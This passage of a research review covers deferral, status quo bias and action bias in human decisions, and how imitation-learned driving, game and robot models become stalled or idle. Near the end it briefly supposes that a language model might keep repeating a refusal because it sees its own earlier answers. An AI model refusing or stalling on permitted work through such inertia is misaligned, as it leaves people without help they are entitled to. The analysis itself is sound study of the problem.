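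Power and Alison interviewed 31 British commanders (15 from fire and rescue services, 12 from the police and 4 from ambulance services) about what made their decisions difficult. They note that simulations leave out the long-term consequences of a real incident. This omission matters because commanders may worry about an inquiry or a court case years later as well as about the next hour.

Even so, *How Uncertainty and Accountability can Derail Strategic 'Save Life' Decisions in Counter-Terrorism* (van den Heuvel, Alison and Crego, 2012) found choice deferral and omission bias in simulated terrorist attacks and traced them to uncertainty and accountability. CREST's *Factors that affect command decision making*, a guide from a British center for research on security threats, also mentions expected regret. It adds that people who must answer for a decision may try to protect themselves by considering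 too much information.

These studies are better at explaining why commanders stall than at showing how often they do, because the interviews asked about difficult decisions and the exercises were designed to include dilemmas. A 2011 study by Claudia van den Heuvel and others found that police officers carried out their strategic decisions in most cases, even though the problems were poorly defined and the circumstances uncertain. Most of the incidents in these studies were also rare rather than unprecedented. Fire services, for example, have fought many fires and train for the kinds they haven't seen.

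### Do people act when they would do better to wait?

The opposite pattern, action bias, appears in some environmental choices. In *Action Bias and Environmental Decisions*, Patt and Zeckhauser (2000) asked people to imagine that they could help one of two sites. People chose to improve one site rather than prevent the other from getting worse, although the wording made this distinction between the sites arbitrary. Since people helped a site either way, this result shows a preference for visible improvement more than a preference for acting over doing nothing. Patt and Zeckhauser also found a stronger form, in which people chose to act to produce a gain even though acting also imposed a loss. This is roughly the reverse of the omission bias in the vaccine experiments.

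The best-known example of action bias comes from soccer. A penalty kick reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to jump or stay put at about the same moment as the kicker picks a direction. Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007), in *Action Bias among Elite Soccer Goalkeepers*, analyzed 286 kicks from top leagues and championships. Keepers jumped 94 percent of the time, although those who stayed in the center saved a much larger share of kicks:

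| Keeper's choice | Share of kicks | Kicks saved | Kicks saved, adjusted for direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump left | 49% | 14% | 12% |
| Jump right | 44% | 13% | 11% |
| Stay in the center | 6% | 33% | 17% |

Keepers stayed in the center only 18 times, and 10 of those kicks went to the center, a much higher share than the 29 percent among all kicks. The last column adjusts for this by showing how many kicks keepers would have saved with each choice if they had faced the same mix of directions. Most of the advantage of staying disappears. The remaining advantage depends on those 10 central kicks, six of which the keepers saved, so staying may be no better than jumping.

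Bar-Eli and colleagues use norm theory to explain why goalkeepers jump. A keeper who jumps the wrong way has done what keepers normally do, while one who stands still and concedes a goal seems not to have tried. Of the 32 top Israeli goalkeepers they surveyed, 25 considered jumping more normal than staying. The survey gave weaker evidence that conceding a goal feels worse after staying. Seventeen keepers said they would feel equally bad either way, and although 11 of the other 15 said they would feel worse after staying, that split could be due to chance.

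*Should I stay or should I go?* (2009) disputes that keepers make a mistake. Bar-Eli and colleagues calculated the best choice given where kickers currently aim, and acknowledge that kickers would stop aiming at the center if keepers always stayed there. The 2009 paper accounts for this response, adds 1,043 penalties from the German league, and concludes that keepers choose almost optimally.

The original data fit this conclusion quite well. Keepers saved 13 percent of kicks to the center, about the same as the 13 percent to the right and 17 percent to the left. If keepers stayed in the center too rarely, kickers should have found it easier to score there.

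The goalkeepers are therefore weak evidence of a bias. They are also among the most experienced decision makers in this literature, so we can't learn from them how people respond to novelty. The survey does show that acting can be the norm, in which case someone who does nothing has to explain why.

### Governments that copied each other

The early months of COVID-19 are the closest thing we have to a test of how people respond to an unprecedented decision. Governments had experienced epidemics before, but they had not closed schools and workplaces on this scale, and nobody knew how well this would work. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) studied members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, in *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*. Almost 80 percent of these countries adopted the same four measures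 within two weeks in March 2020, although they differed in how far the virus had spread, how old their populations were and how prepared their hospitals were.

Sebhatu and colleagues modeled how long each of 36 countries took to adopt a Covid-19 measure nationwide after its first confirmed case. Each additional adoption in a country's region raised that country's daily chance of adopting by about 32 percent, with a plausible range of 13 to 54 percent. The number of deaths in a country was a poor predictor of when it adopted. More democratic countries acted more slowly but responded more strongly to what their neighbors did.

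Neighboring countries might also act together because they share a threat. Travelers carry a virus across nearby borders, and official counts missed many cases when tests were scarce. Sebhatu and colleagues' results held when they adjusted for deaths or confirmed cases, and when they accounted for the World Health Organization's declaration of a pandemic on March 11. But these adjustments can't account for a danger that governments could sense but the statistics didn't record.

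Later evidence makes it more likely that governments copied each other. Curini, Daniele and Stanig (2025), in *Decision-Making in the Dark*, studied OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022 and found that governments tightened restrictions after their neighbors did, but did not relax them when their neighbors relaxed theirs. If shared waves of infection explained the whole pattern, we would expect relaxation to spread too, because waves also recede across borders.

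In *Policy emulation and government intervention*, published by the free-market foundation ECAEF, one of the researchers reports that a rise in the strictness of neighboring countries' measures had about twice the effect on a government's own measures as a comparable rise in deaths at home. Governments also followed the nearest countries instead of those that had contained the virus best. This suggests that they weren't mainly learning what worked, though in the first weeks they could hardly have known which countries were doing well.

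Copying other governments can protect a government from blame as well as give it information. Sebhatu and colleagues suggest that a government avoids looking like a laggard by adopting a measure when others do. Once many countries had closed their schools, a leader who kept schools open would have had to defend an unusual choice.

Once governments had imposed restrictions, the restrictions became the new status quo. ECAEF's summary says leaders were slow to lift them because new committees depended on the emergency for their existence, people overestimated the risks of reopening, and leaders feared that a reversal would make them look incompetent. The summary concludes that governments probably kept strict measures for too long. Data on copying can't be used to judge that conclusion, which depends on weighing the measures' harms and benefits, but the slow relaxation looks much like ordinary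 status quo bias.

The first government to act had nobody to copy, but later ones could look to its example, so their decision was closer to one that was merely unfamiliar to them. When people have no example to follow, they tend to compare the situation to older problems that seem similar. Patt and Zeckhauser describe how economists and ecologists did this with climate change. Many economists pointed to environmental problems that technology and markets had solved, and recommended gradual steps. Many ecologists pointed to collapsed fisheries and farmland that had turned to desert, and wanted immediate action.

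### Groups and delegation

Unprecedented decisions often fall to groups, which seem to defer more than their members would alone. White, Hafenbrädl and colleagues (2011), in *Are groups more likely to defer choice than their members?*, reanalyzed two experiments in which people chose among three job candidates, first alone and then in groups of three. Twelve percent of the 222 individuals chose to hire nobody, compared with 42 percent of the 74 groups.

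Disagreement explains much of this gap. The experimenters had given the members different information, and in 33 groups each member started out favoring a different candidate. Twelve of those groups hired nobody, although none of their members had wanted that. Such an even split is probably less common outside the laboratory. Participants were also supposed to reject all candidates only if they thought none was suitable, so some of these decisions were refusals rather than deferrals.

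White and colleagues then ran a game at a university open day with 174 groups of two to eight people, most of them children. The groups chose boats to take Ulysses home from Troy, and they could pass on one set of boats to see another. When passing carried no penalty, groups passed 15.5 percent of the time, and their members passed 11.7 percent of the time in their own choices. When passing meant losing a day of travel, both rates fell to between 5 and 6 percent. The penalty, which everyone could see, reduced deferral, but it left so few deferrals that a small difference between groups and individuals would have been hard to detect. When passing tied with a boat for the most votes, groups passed in 32 of 43 cases.

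If these results carry over to emergencies, a committee is most likely to stall when its members disagree and the harm from delay is hard to see. Both conditions are common at the start of a new kind of crisis.

People can also delegate. Mary Steffel and Elanor Williams reported in 2018 that people delegate choices they might regret, though Han and colleagues found no reliable sign that delegating reduces regret. During the pandemic, some governments set up special committees that bypassed the usual health authorities. Asking an expert is often sensible because they may know a lot about similar problems. But nobody has experience of an unprecedented decision, so delegating it may shift responsibility more than it improves the choice.

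### When do people wait, act, copy or ask?

Visible harm makes action more likely. Patt and Zeckhauser note that countries signed an ambitious treaty to protect the ozone layer only after scientists found a hole over Antarctica, which people could picture more easily than a falling concentration of molecules. A commander who can see that people are in danger also has a reason to hurry, but this doesn't help much if any order could kill someone.

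Accountability contributed to stalling in the counter-terrorism simulations, but during the pandemic it seems to have pushed governments to act. This may depend on which mistake people expect to be blamed for. A police commander who orders a raid that goes wrong is responsible for a specific decision. A government whose neighbors have all closed their schools may face more criticism for doing nothing. If so, accountable people will tend to do whatever their critics consider normal. When a situation is so new that nobody knows what is normal, asking for advice or waiting for someone else to act may look safest.

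People may not know what counts as leaving things as they are. Patt and Zeckhauser observe that economists usually treat an economy without new limits on carbon emissions as the status quo for climate policy, although the climate would change without those limits. One could equally call today's climate the status quo, which limiting emissions would preserve. In March 2020, keeping schools open preserved daily life but let the virus spread. People who prefer the current state can't act on that preference until they decide which state they mean.

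People can also quickly change what they regard as the status quo. When a Vermont ski resort wanted to light a mountain for night skiing, opponents said the lights would ruin the area's rural character. The state allowed a one-year trial. During that year, night skiing lost its economic appeal, but most of the opposition faded and the lights stayed.

The evidence doesn't justify calling deferral the typical response to an unprecedented situation. Evidence of stalling comes mostly from incidents and exercises that researchers chose because the decisions were hard, whereas most OECD governments adopted drastic measures within the same two weeks. But many of those governments had already let several weeks pass since their first confirmed case. A government that acts only when its neighbors do has still delayed, whether out of indecision or because the threat looked small. The most common pattern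 may therefore be to delay until somebody else acts. Someone who has only bad options and no one to follow is probably more likely to stall.

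## When is waiting or keeping the status quo a mistake?

Waiting makes sense when an action is hard to undo and the person will soon know more about it. It is a mistake when delay has a downside and can't do any good. People seem to wait in both situations, and an observer often can't tell which one they are in.

### The value of keeping an option open

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers a government choosing whether to develop a wilderness or preserve it. If the government preserves the land, it can still develop it next year, but it can't undo development. If it expects to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value, called quasi-option value, even if the government isn't averse to risk. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck found a similar option value in business investment in their 1994 book.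 A company that buys fishing boats, for example, can't easily turn them into anything else if the fish disappear. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates their book to the earlier work on preservation.

Suppose an irreversible act will turn out to be worth either 100 or −80, with equal chances, and not acting is worth zero. On average, acting now is worth

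$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times (-80) = 10.$$

Now suppose the person can wait, at a cost of 5, and find out which it is. They will then act only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

$$0.5 \times 100 + 0.5 \times 0 - 5 = 45.$$

Waiting is much better than acting now, and acting now is better than never acting. But if the person will learn nothing in the meantime, waiting is worth only 5, because they face the same gamble later and lose 5 to the delay.

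The information doesn't have to be perfect. If a forecast is right with probability $q$, whichever way things turn out, and the person acts only on a good forecast, waiting is worth

$$0.5\,[100q - 80(1-q)] - 5 = 90q - 45.$$

Waiting still beats acting now if the forecast is right 70 percent of the time, which makes waiting worth 18, but not if it is right only 60 percent of the time, which makes waiting worth 9.

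The OECD's discussion of cost-benefit analysis gives three conditions for this extra value: uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more. Changing any of them can remove the case for waiting. For example, if the person could undo a bad result and lose only 10 instead of 80, acting now would be worth 45, the same as waiting.

For option value to favor waiting, people must also be able to learn by waiting. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time whether or not anyone developed the land. But the farmer with the new wheat could find out whether it suited the soil only by planting it. Option value favors whichever choice leaves more possibilities open, and sometimes that means acting, because delay can be irreversible. If a species dies out while a government studies whether to protect it, the government can't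 use what it learns.

### Do people wait too long over big decisions?

In *Heads or Tails*, Levitt (2020) tested this by asking people to let a coin decide. For about a year from January 2013, visitors to a website could choose a decision they were struggling with, such as whether to quit a job or leave a partner, and toss a virtual coin. Heads usually meant making the change within two months, and tails meant keeping things as they were for at least that long. The study covered 22,511 tosses, with follow-up surveys after two and six months. About 30 percent of participants also named a friend or relative who could report on them.

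Many people followed the result of the coin toss. Outside raters had helped sort the questions into important ones, such as whether to have a child, and less important ones, such as whether to dye one's hair. After two months, getting heads had raised the share of people who made an important change by 11 percentage points and the share who made a less important change by 36 points.

People who had made an important change were about one point happier after six months, on a ten-point scale, than people who hadn't. That gap is weak evidence that changing made them happier, because the two groups differed in many other ways. Comparing people by their coin result is fairer, because chance alone decided who got heads. Levitt's estimates imply that after six months, people who got heads on an important question were about 0.24 points happier than people who got tails. If the coin affected happiness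 only by leading about 11 in every 100 people to change, those people must account for the whole difference, so changing made them about 2.15 points happier on average (0.24 divided by 0.112).

| Decisions | Survey | Simple gap between changers and others | Effect of changing, estimated from the coin | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important | 2 months | 0.78 | 0.55 | −0.4 to 1.5 |
| Important | 6 months | 1.01 | 2.15 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
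| Less important | 2 months | 0.21 | −0.07 | −0.3 to 0.2 |
| Less important | 6 months | 0.19 | −0.08 | −0.5 to 0.3 |

If people who can't decide are indifferent, changing should make them no happier on average than staying. Levitt therefore concludes that people may be too cautious about big changes, but he calls the results "merely suggestive."

That caution is justified, because dividing by 0.112 also multiplies any error by about nine. If getting heads cheered people up by 0.1 points for some other reason, perhaps because they liked being told they could leave, the estimated effect of changing would be too high by 0.9 points. The estimated gain from quitting a job is 5.2 points, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 9.7. Since participants' average happiness was already about 7 out of 10, a typical gain of 5 points is hard to believe.

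Missing answers are another problem. The six-month estimate for important decisions uses 2,874 responses from about 8,000 tosses, partly because the study ended before some people were due their second survey. If happy people who got heads were especially likely to reply, changing would look better than it was. Levitt used the reports from friends and relatives to check for this bias. He found no clear sign of it for important decisions, but the six-month check covered fewer than 500 people. He did find it for less important decisions after six months.

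The participants also selected themselves. Most had heard about the study through media connected with *Freakonomics*, the book Levitt co-wrote, and they tended to be young, male and highly educated. Someone who visits a website to toss a coin about quitting a job has probably wanted to quit for some time. Levitt replies that if the participants were simply people who put off obvious changes, changing should have made them much happier within two months. But the two-month estimate is too imprecise to rule out a gain of 1.5 points.

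Even if the estimate is right, some of these people may have had good reason to hesitate because of option value. If waiting reduced the value by 40 instead of 5 in the earlier example, it would be worth 10, the same as acting now. Someone in that position has no reason to prefer acting now to waiting, although acting now is clearly better than never acting. Similarly, people who quit could be happier six months later than people who stayed, even if those who stayed weren't wrong to wait for more information. People also care about things besides their own happiness over six months, such as their children or their savings. The study is decent evidence that some people on the verge of a big change would be happier if they made it, but it can't show whether people who aren't considering a change should make one.

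### Waiting for an answer that won't matter

Waiting for information is harder to defend when the answer won't change the decision. Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir described people doing this in 1998. In one of their problems, students considered taking a course that would be taught by either a very popular instructor or a less popular one. Most put off the choice until they knew which. But when students knew from the start that the less popular instructor would teach it, and couldn't defer, the great majority enrolled.

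Duncan, Wengrovitz and colleagues (2007), in *Weighing waiting*, tested whether people would pay to do this. In one experiment, 160 students imagined a CD player on sale for $120, half the usual price. Their amplifier had recently broken, and they would learn the next day whether they had to pay $90 for the repair. They could buy the player, turn it down, or pay a nonrefundable fee to have the store hold it until they found out. In a separate group who knew they owed the $90, 87 percent bought the player, so for most people, finding out about the repair bill shouldn't have changed the decision.

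A similar experiment used a course with either six seats or one seat left, so that waiting meant risking the place. In both experiments, half of the students already knew the bad news and had nothing to learn by waiting. These are the percentages who waited, with 40 students in each group:

| Cost of waiting | Answer comes tomorrow | Bad news already known |
|---|---|---|
| Course, six seats left | 48 | 32 |
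| Course, one seat left | 0 | 21 |
| CD player, $5 fee | 35 | 43 |
| CD player, $25 fee | 3 | 27 |

About a third of students would pay $5 to wait for an answer that few of them needed. But slightly more would pay $5 to wait when no answer was coming, so they may not have been paying for information. Orit Tykocinski and Bradley Ruffle proposed in 2003 that people wait to become more confident about a choice they already lean toward. They found that people waited more when they were less confident in their first preference, and when the offered delay was a week instead of a day.

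When waiting cost more, almost nobody waited to learn about the repair bill, but a fifth to a quarter of those who already knew the news was bad still put off the choice. Duncan and colleagues suggest that a student who doesn't yet know about the bill can decide to buy because buying would clearly be right if the news were good and might be right if it were bad. A student who knows the news is bad knows only that buying might be right.

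These results are weak evidence that people will pay a lot for useless information, and better evidence that people put off hard choices even when they won't learn anything new from outside. Waiting can still be reasonable. A night's thought may be worth $5 to someone who is unsure about spending $120, because they may work out what they want. Spending $25 on it is harder to justify, though the students were spending imaginary money.

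### The reversal test

In Levitt's study, people could report how their decisions had turned out. Nobody can do that for a change that no one has tried. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to examine people's reasons instead. Their main example is a safe, affordable method of raising human intelligence, and the test goes like this:

1. Someone judges that raising intelligence would make the world worse overall, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons.
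2. Ask whether lowering intelligence would make the world better.
3. If they say that would be worse too, they are committed to thinking that today's level is better than the levels just above and below it.
4. Ask them to explain why. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test works because when something can take many values, few of them are likely to be better than the values on either side. It would be quite a coincidence if human intelligence were at one of those points. Someone who thinks less intelligence would be an improvement passes the test immediately, however odd the view. Others can pass by giving a good reason to think the current level is best. The ratio of heart size to body size, for instance, is probably close to the best value, because evolution has had a long time to adjust it and the heart's job hasn't changed.

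The test works less well for large changes, since the best value could lie between the current level and the proposed one. It also needs something that people can turn up or down, so it's hard to use on a decision like quitting a job, which has no obvious opposite.

Transition costs are a common reason for keeping something that isn't ideal. The metric system may be better than American units, but switching could cost the United States more than it would gain. If children became smarter, schools would need new curricula. Bostrom and Ord answer that a society would bear such costs only once, while the benefits would be permanent. But they admit that people have to weigh the costs against the benefits partly by intuition, which status quo bias could also influence.

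They therefore add a second test, in which a poison gets into the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Scientists can prevent the loss with a gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, and most people would presumably accept it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, so intelligence will rise above its old level unless someone adds more poison to the water. Hardly anyone would want to do that. If it's good to let intelligence rise in this case, despite the new curricula, it should also be good to raise it when there was never any poison.

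This *double reversal test* may replace status quo bias with omission bias. In the final step, people can keep intelligence at its old level only by poisoning the water. Someone with a strong omission bias would refuse to do that, whatever they thought about intelligence. Ritov and Baron's experiments give this worry some support, since people tended to give up the status quo when keeping it required action. Bostrom and Ord say they are comparing only consequences, and they leave open whether acting differs morally from allowing. But people who picture someone pouring poison into a reservoir may find it hard to judge the consequences separately from the act.

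Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, raises the more basic objection that favoring the status quo can be fully rational. Some of his reasons are familiar, such as transition costs, uncertainty about the alternative and the effort of deciding again, but he also defends a bias toward valuable things that already exist. He opens with New Coke, which did much better than the original in blind taste tests when Coca-Cola introduced it in 1985. Customers objected because the company had withdrawn the old drink, not because they disliked the taste of the new one.

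Friendship may be a better example than soft drinks. Most people wouldn't trade an old friend for a new one who was slightly funnier or duller. If friends mattered only for how good their company is, people would fail the reversal test by refusing both trades. But they can explain both refusals by the value they place on this particular friend. For Nebel, the reason to keep an existing thing is its value, which people could lose only because it exists, and Nebel doesn't claim that being the status quo is itself a reason to prefer something.

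This defense seems right for friends, and perhaps for old forests and languages. It is much weaker for the students who favored a 70/30 safety budget because it was labeled current in the questionnaire, since it's hard to see what they would have lost by changing it. Critics of raising intelligence would have to say which valuable thing a small increase would destroy. If they can, they have answered the reversal test, and the remaining disagreement is about how much that thing is worth.

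### The same wait for different reasons

Suppose three shoppers each pay $5 to have a store hold a CD player until tomorrow. The first is waiting to hear whether a warranty covers a repair, and can afford the player only if it does. The second is waiting for the same answer but will buy the player either way. The third agreed to the hold without thinking because the clerk suggested it. The first has a good reason to wait, the second has a poor one, and the third has none, but the store's records are the same for all three.

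We could learn a little more from later purchases. If 90 percent of shoppers who waited bought the player after good news and 60 percent bought it after bad news, the news probably made the difference for about 30 in every 100. We still wouldn't know which 30, and a store seldom knows about its customers' repair bills. Records of people who did nothing, such as the Harvard employees who kept Blue Cross, are no more informative. Asking people for their reasons doesn't always help, because many can't give any, as happened with the college pension scheme.

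To learn when waiting is worthwhile from these choices, we therefore need to know what the person could have found out, what they lost by delaying, and whether they could have undone the alternative. In the numerical example, waiting was worth 45 when it brought an answer and 5 when it didn't. If the record contains only the choice, a system trained to imitate it would get the same example in both cases.

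## What would a system trained to copy human choices learn from this behavior?

The system would learn how often people defer, keep what they have or act in each situation, provided the data record all three. It could also end up much more passive than the people it copies, either because of how it turns probabilities into actions or because it has learned to repeat its previous action.

### What the training objective rewards

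The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioral cloning. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) writes the objective of behavioral cloning as maximizing the sum of the log-probabilities the model gives to the recorded actions. This is the same as minimizing the average negative log-probability, or log loss. The loss is small when the model gave the person's action a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

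Suppose that in one situation 60 percent of people defer, 25 percent choose A and 15 percent choose B. If the model gives these responses the probabilities $q_D$, $q_A$ and $q_B$, its average loss is

$$L = -0.60 \ln q_D - 0.25 \ln q_A - 0.15 \ln q_B.$$

| Model's probabilities for deferring, A and B | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 0.94 |
| 90%, 5%, 5% | 1.26 |
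| 100%, 0%, 0% | Infinite |

The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human frequencies. A small increase in a response's probability lowers the loss in proportion to the human frequency divided by the model's probability. If this ratio is higher for one response than for another, shifting probability from the second to the first lowers the loss. The loss reaches its minimum when the ratio is the same for every response. Since the probabilities and the frequencies each add up to 100 percent, they must then be identical.

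Nothing in the formula depends on whether deferring was wise, so an ideal learner with enough data copies the 60 percent either way.

### Sampling or taking the likeliest action

A model that picks its action at random according to these probabilities defers 60 percent of the time, as people do. A model that always takes the most likely action defers every time, even though 40 percent of people made a choice. Developers can get a result in between by lowering a setting called temperature, which makes the most likely action even more likely before the model samples. For example, squaring the three probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 100 percent raises deferral to 81 percent.

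A model that always takes the likeliest action exaggerates the most common human choice, so it can eliminate deferral as well as increase it. In Tversky and Shafir's CD-player experiment, 34 percent of people waited when the store offered one player and 46 percent when it offered two. Such a model, trained on these choices, would never wait with one player and always wait with two. It would turn a 12-point difference, which later replications have put in doubt, into a 100-point difference.

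Different populations could also produce the 60 percent figure. Perhaps 60 percent of people always defer and the rest never do, or perhaps everyone has a 60 percent chance of deferring each time. The two cases look the same in a single decision. Over five decisions, 60 percent of people would defer every time in the first case, but only about 8 percent would in the second (0.6⁵).

A model that looks at each decision separately learns the same probabilities in both cases, and defers all five times about 8 percent of the time. Real people are probably a mixture of the two. In the headset experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, about a third of the people who were free to defer did so at least once, and that third deferred on nearly half of the sets. A model that looks at each set separately would defer on about one in six, which is more often than the people who never deferred and less often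 than the others did on average.

A model that can see earlier decisions could learn the difference, but it could also be misled by its own decisions. Suppose the people who always defer have heard about a sale next week, and the data don't mention it. The model learns that one deferral predicts the next. If it then happens to defer once, it will keep deferring as those people do, without the information that gave them a reason to wait. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes 2021 work by Ortega and others that traces such errors, called causal delusion, to hidden factors that influenced the person being copied.

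### Repeating the previous action

A model trained to imitate people can also become passive because people usually keep doing what they were already doing. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a driver waits at a red light and presses the accelerator when it turns green. A model that repeats the driver's previous action predicts every moment correctly except the one when the driver starts moving. When this model drives the car, it repeats its own previous action, so it never leaves the light.

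Wen and colleagues looked for this "copycat" behavior in six simulated robots, using models that could see the two most recent observations. In all six, the model's next action was easier to predict from its earlier actions than the expert's next action was from the expert's earlier actions. For a hopping robot, the prediction error for the model was about one-eighth of the error for the expert. Models with more predictable actions tended to perform worse, and some models controlling a running robot never started to move.

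de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, describe a related mistake. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so a model that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on. They also cite a driving experiment by Wang and others in which one model could see the car's recent path and another could not. The model with this history was better at predicting recorded driving that it hadn't trained on, but it needed more than twice as many interventions when it drove. A good score on human data therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will act like the human.

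Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found cars that stopped and didn't restart, which they called the inertia problem. A stationary car in the training data nearly always stays stationary for the next moment, so the model learns to associate low speed with not accelerating. The table shows how often simulated trips through a town without traffic ran out of time, in most cases probably because the car had stopped for good:

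| Test conditions | Trained on 10 hours of driving | Trained on 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar town and weather | 1% | 2% |
| New weather | 1% | 1% |
| New town | 13% | 8% |
| New town and new weather | 4% | 42% |

Codevilla and colleagues conclude that more data made the inertia problem worse. But most of the increase in this table comes from one combination of conditions, and the larger dataset helped in a new town with familiar weather. Results also varied a lot between models trained on the same data with different random seeds, so the 42 percent may partly reflect an unlucky run. The demonstrator was a driving program that knew the position of every car and pedestrian, so human hesitation can't have caused the stalling.

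Training the model to predict the car's speed as well reduced the problem but did not solve it. A later system built to fix the problem also occasionally got stuck at traffic lights, according to *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023).

OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) reports a similar excess in a model that learned to play Minecraft from videos of human players. People pressed no key and didn't move the mouse in 35 percent of recorded moments, for instance because they were waiting for something in the game or had gone to get a glass of water. Early versions of the model were often idle for more than 95 percent of the time.

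Small errors can add up to a large gap. Let $g$ be the chance that an active player goes idle in the next frame, and $r$ the chance that an idle player becomes active again. In the long run, the share of idle frames is

$$\frac{g}{g + r}.$$

If $g$ is 2.7 percent and $r$ is 5 percent, the player is idle 35 percent of the time. A model that gets $g$ right but puts $r$ at 1 percent is idle 73 percent of the time. A model that always takes the likeliest action would never move again once it was idle, because in every frame staying idle is more likely than moving.

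When OpenAI's researchers removed idle frames from the data, the model made more tools and other items. Removing only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better than removing all of them, so some short pauses may have been useful.

One version of the model was often idle, even though its training data contained no idle frames, because it decided separately whether to press each key. For example, if players always press exactly one of two keys, each half the time, a model that decides on each key independently will press neither a quarter of the time.

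### Do newer robots still stall?

Some do, and the cause is often as simple as the first few seconds of a recording. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, trained four widely used robot models on the same recordings of a person steering a robot arm to put a green ball in a basket. Each recording began with a pause, typically 2.8 seconds long, before the operator moved. These are the numbers of test runs in which the arm never started:

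| Model | Trained with the pause | Trained without the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 106 of 110 | 15 of 150 |
| SmolVLA | 94 of 200 | Not tested |
| ACT | 0 of 300 | Not tested |
| π0.5 | 0 of 310 | Not tested |

The recording started too early, and Diffusion Policy apparently learned to stay in the starting position, even though the operator had no difficulty deciding what to do with the ball.

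Each model plans a short sequence of movements at a time, and Cowling suggests that the length of this sequence affects whether the model freezes. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA plan about 1.6 seconds ahead, which is shorter than the typical pause, so their training examples from the starting position often contained no movement. ACT plans 3.3 seconds ahead, so most of its examples included the start of the movement. This explanation is incomplete, because π0.5 plans no further ahead than SmolVLA but never froze.

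Human hesitation can also get into the data. *MoMaGen* (2025) reports that people controlling a simulated robot often paused before grasping an object because depth was hard to judge. The researchers removed these pauses before training.

Chen, Brakel and colleagues (*Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2025) found that robots copied the pauses people made before difficult movements. In nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, 85 percent of their main model's failed attempts included idling. The model kept predicting nearly the same tiny movement, rather than alternating between plans as an undecided person might.

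Idling may not have caused most of these failures. Chen and colleagues nudged the arms back toward their starting position whenever the robot idled, and success rose by only about 4 percentage points on average. Removing small movements from the data and making the robot follow each plan for longer cut idling to 3.5 percent of failures, but often worsened overall performance. The small movements before a grasp may include the precise adjustments that make it work.

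Developers who remove inaction therefore have to guess which waiting had a purpose. *CrafterDojo* (2025) describes data from a scripted expert playing a survival game. About half of the expert's actions did nothing. The researchers removed all idle actions during sleep and other idle runs shorter than 20 steps, but kept longer runs because they might be strategic. This cut the idle share to 3 percent and improved the imitator's performance. But length is a rough guide to purpose, since a human player who leaves the room also produces a long idle run.

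Stalling can also persist in robots that have the necessary skills. *CoachSI* (2026) tested two models that succeeded at about 80 percent or more of single-step tasks. Once they stalled in a longer task, 97 percent of attempts to continue made no further progress within 320 steps. Telling a stalled robot the right next step made it 4.6 times as likely to complete that step, but it still did so only about 13 percent of the time. Some of the stalled robots may have been moving without making progress, rather than doing nothing.

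Larger models and datasets also appear to help. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (Yue, Salia and colleagues, 2026) reports that scaling up imitation improved causal reasoning in a model that plays video games. This result and the success of ACT and π0.5 make it unlikely that every imitator becomes inert. But developers still have to check whether their own model does, and its score on recorded human actions may not reveal the problem.

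All these systems choose an action many times a second, whereas a person might choose a pension plan once in ten years. The robot results are most informative about systems that act repeatedly and can see what they have just done. A language model in a long conversation also sees its own earlier answers, so it might repeat a refusal for a similar reason, but experiments on robot arms can't show that it does.

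### Decisions that leave no record

A shop's sales records lead to the opposite error. If 60 of every 100 shoppers defer, 25 buy A and 15 buy B, the shop records only the 40 purchases. A model trained to match these records perfectly gives A a probability of 62.5 percent and B 37.5 percent, and never defers, even though most of the shoppers did.

If the shop records a share $k$ of the deferrals, perhaps because some customers ask it to hold an item, the model learns to defer with probability

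$$\frac{0.6k}{0.6k + 0.4}.$$

When one deferral in ten leaves a record, the model defers 13 percent of the time.

How passive a model becomes can therefore depend on how the data were collected. A log that records only purchases leaves out a shopper who thinks for ten minutes and walks away. A camera that takes one picture a second records 600 moments in which the same shopper buys nothing. The Minecraft and robot recordings are like the camera, which is one reason developers remove idle frames.

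Institutions often keep more complete records of people who stay with what they have than of people who postpone a decision. Harvard's benefits office had a record of every employee's health plan each year, whether or not the employee had thought about it. Only about 3 percent switched in a year, so a model trained on those files would get about 97 examples of staying for every 3 of switching. It could learn a strong preference for the current plan.

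Another gap is that text mostly describes choices instead of recording them as they happen. A base model predicts what people will write next, which may differ from what they do. Someone who buys a laptop may write a review, but someone who looks at two laptops and goes home will probably write nothing. Stories also tend to leave out the evenings when a character thought about changing jobs and did nothing.

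Some text contains real choices, such as an email accepting an offer or a message asking for another week. But a language model is also trained on advice columns that recommend waiting before deciding, business books that praise quick action, and research papers on status quo bias. It can learn to explain deferral accurately without deferring as often as people do. Because these influences could make a model more or less likely to favor inaction, researchers can't use data on human choices to predict how often it will do so. They have to test the models themselves.

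### When there is no human behavior to match

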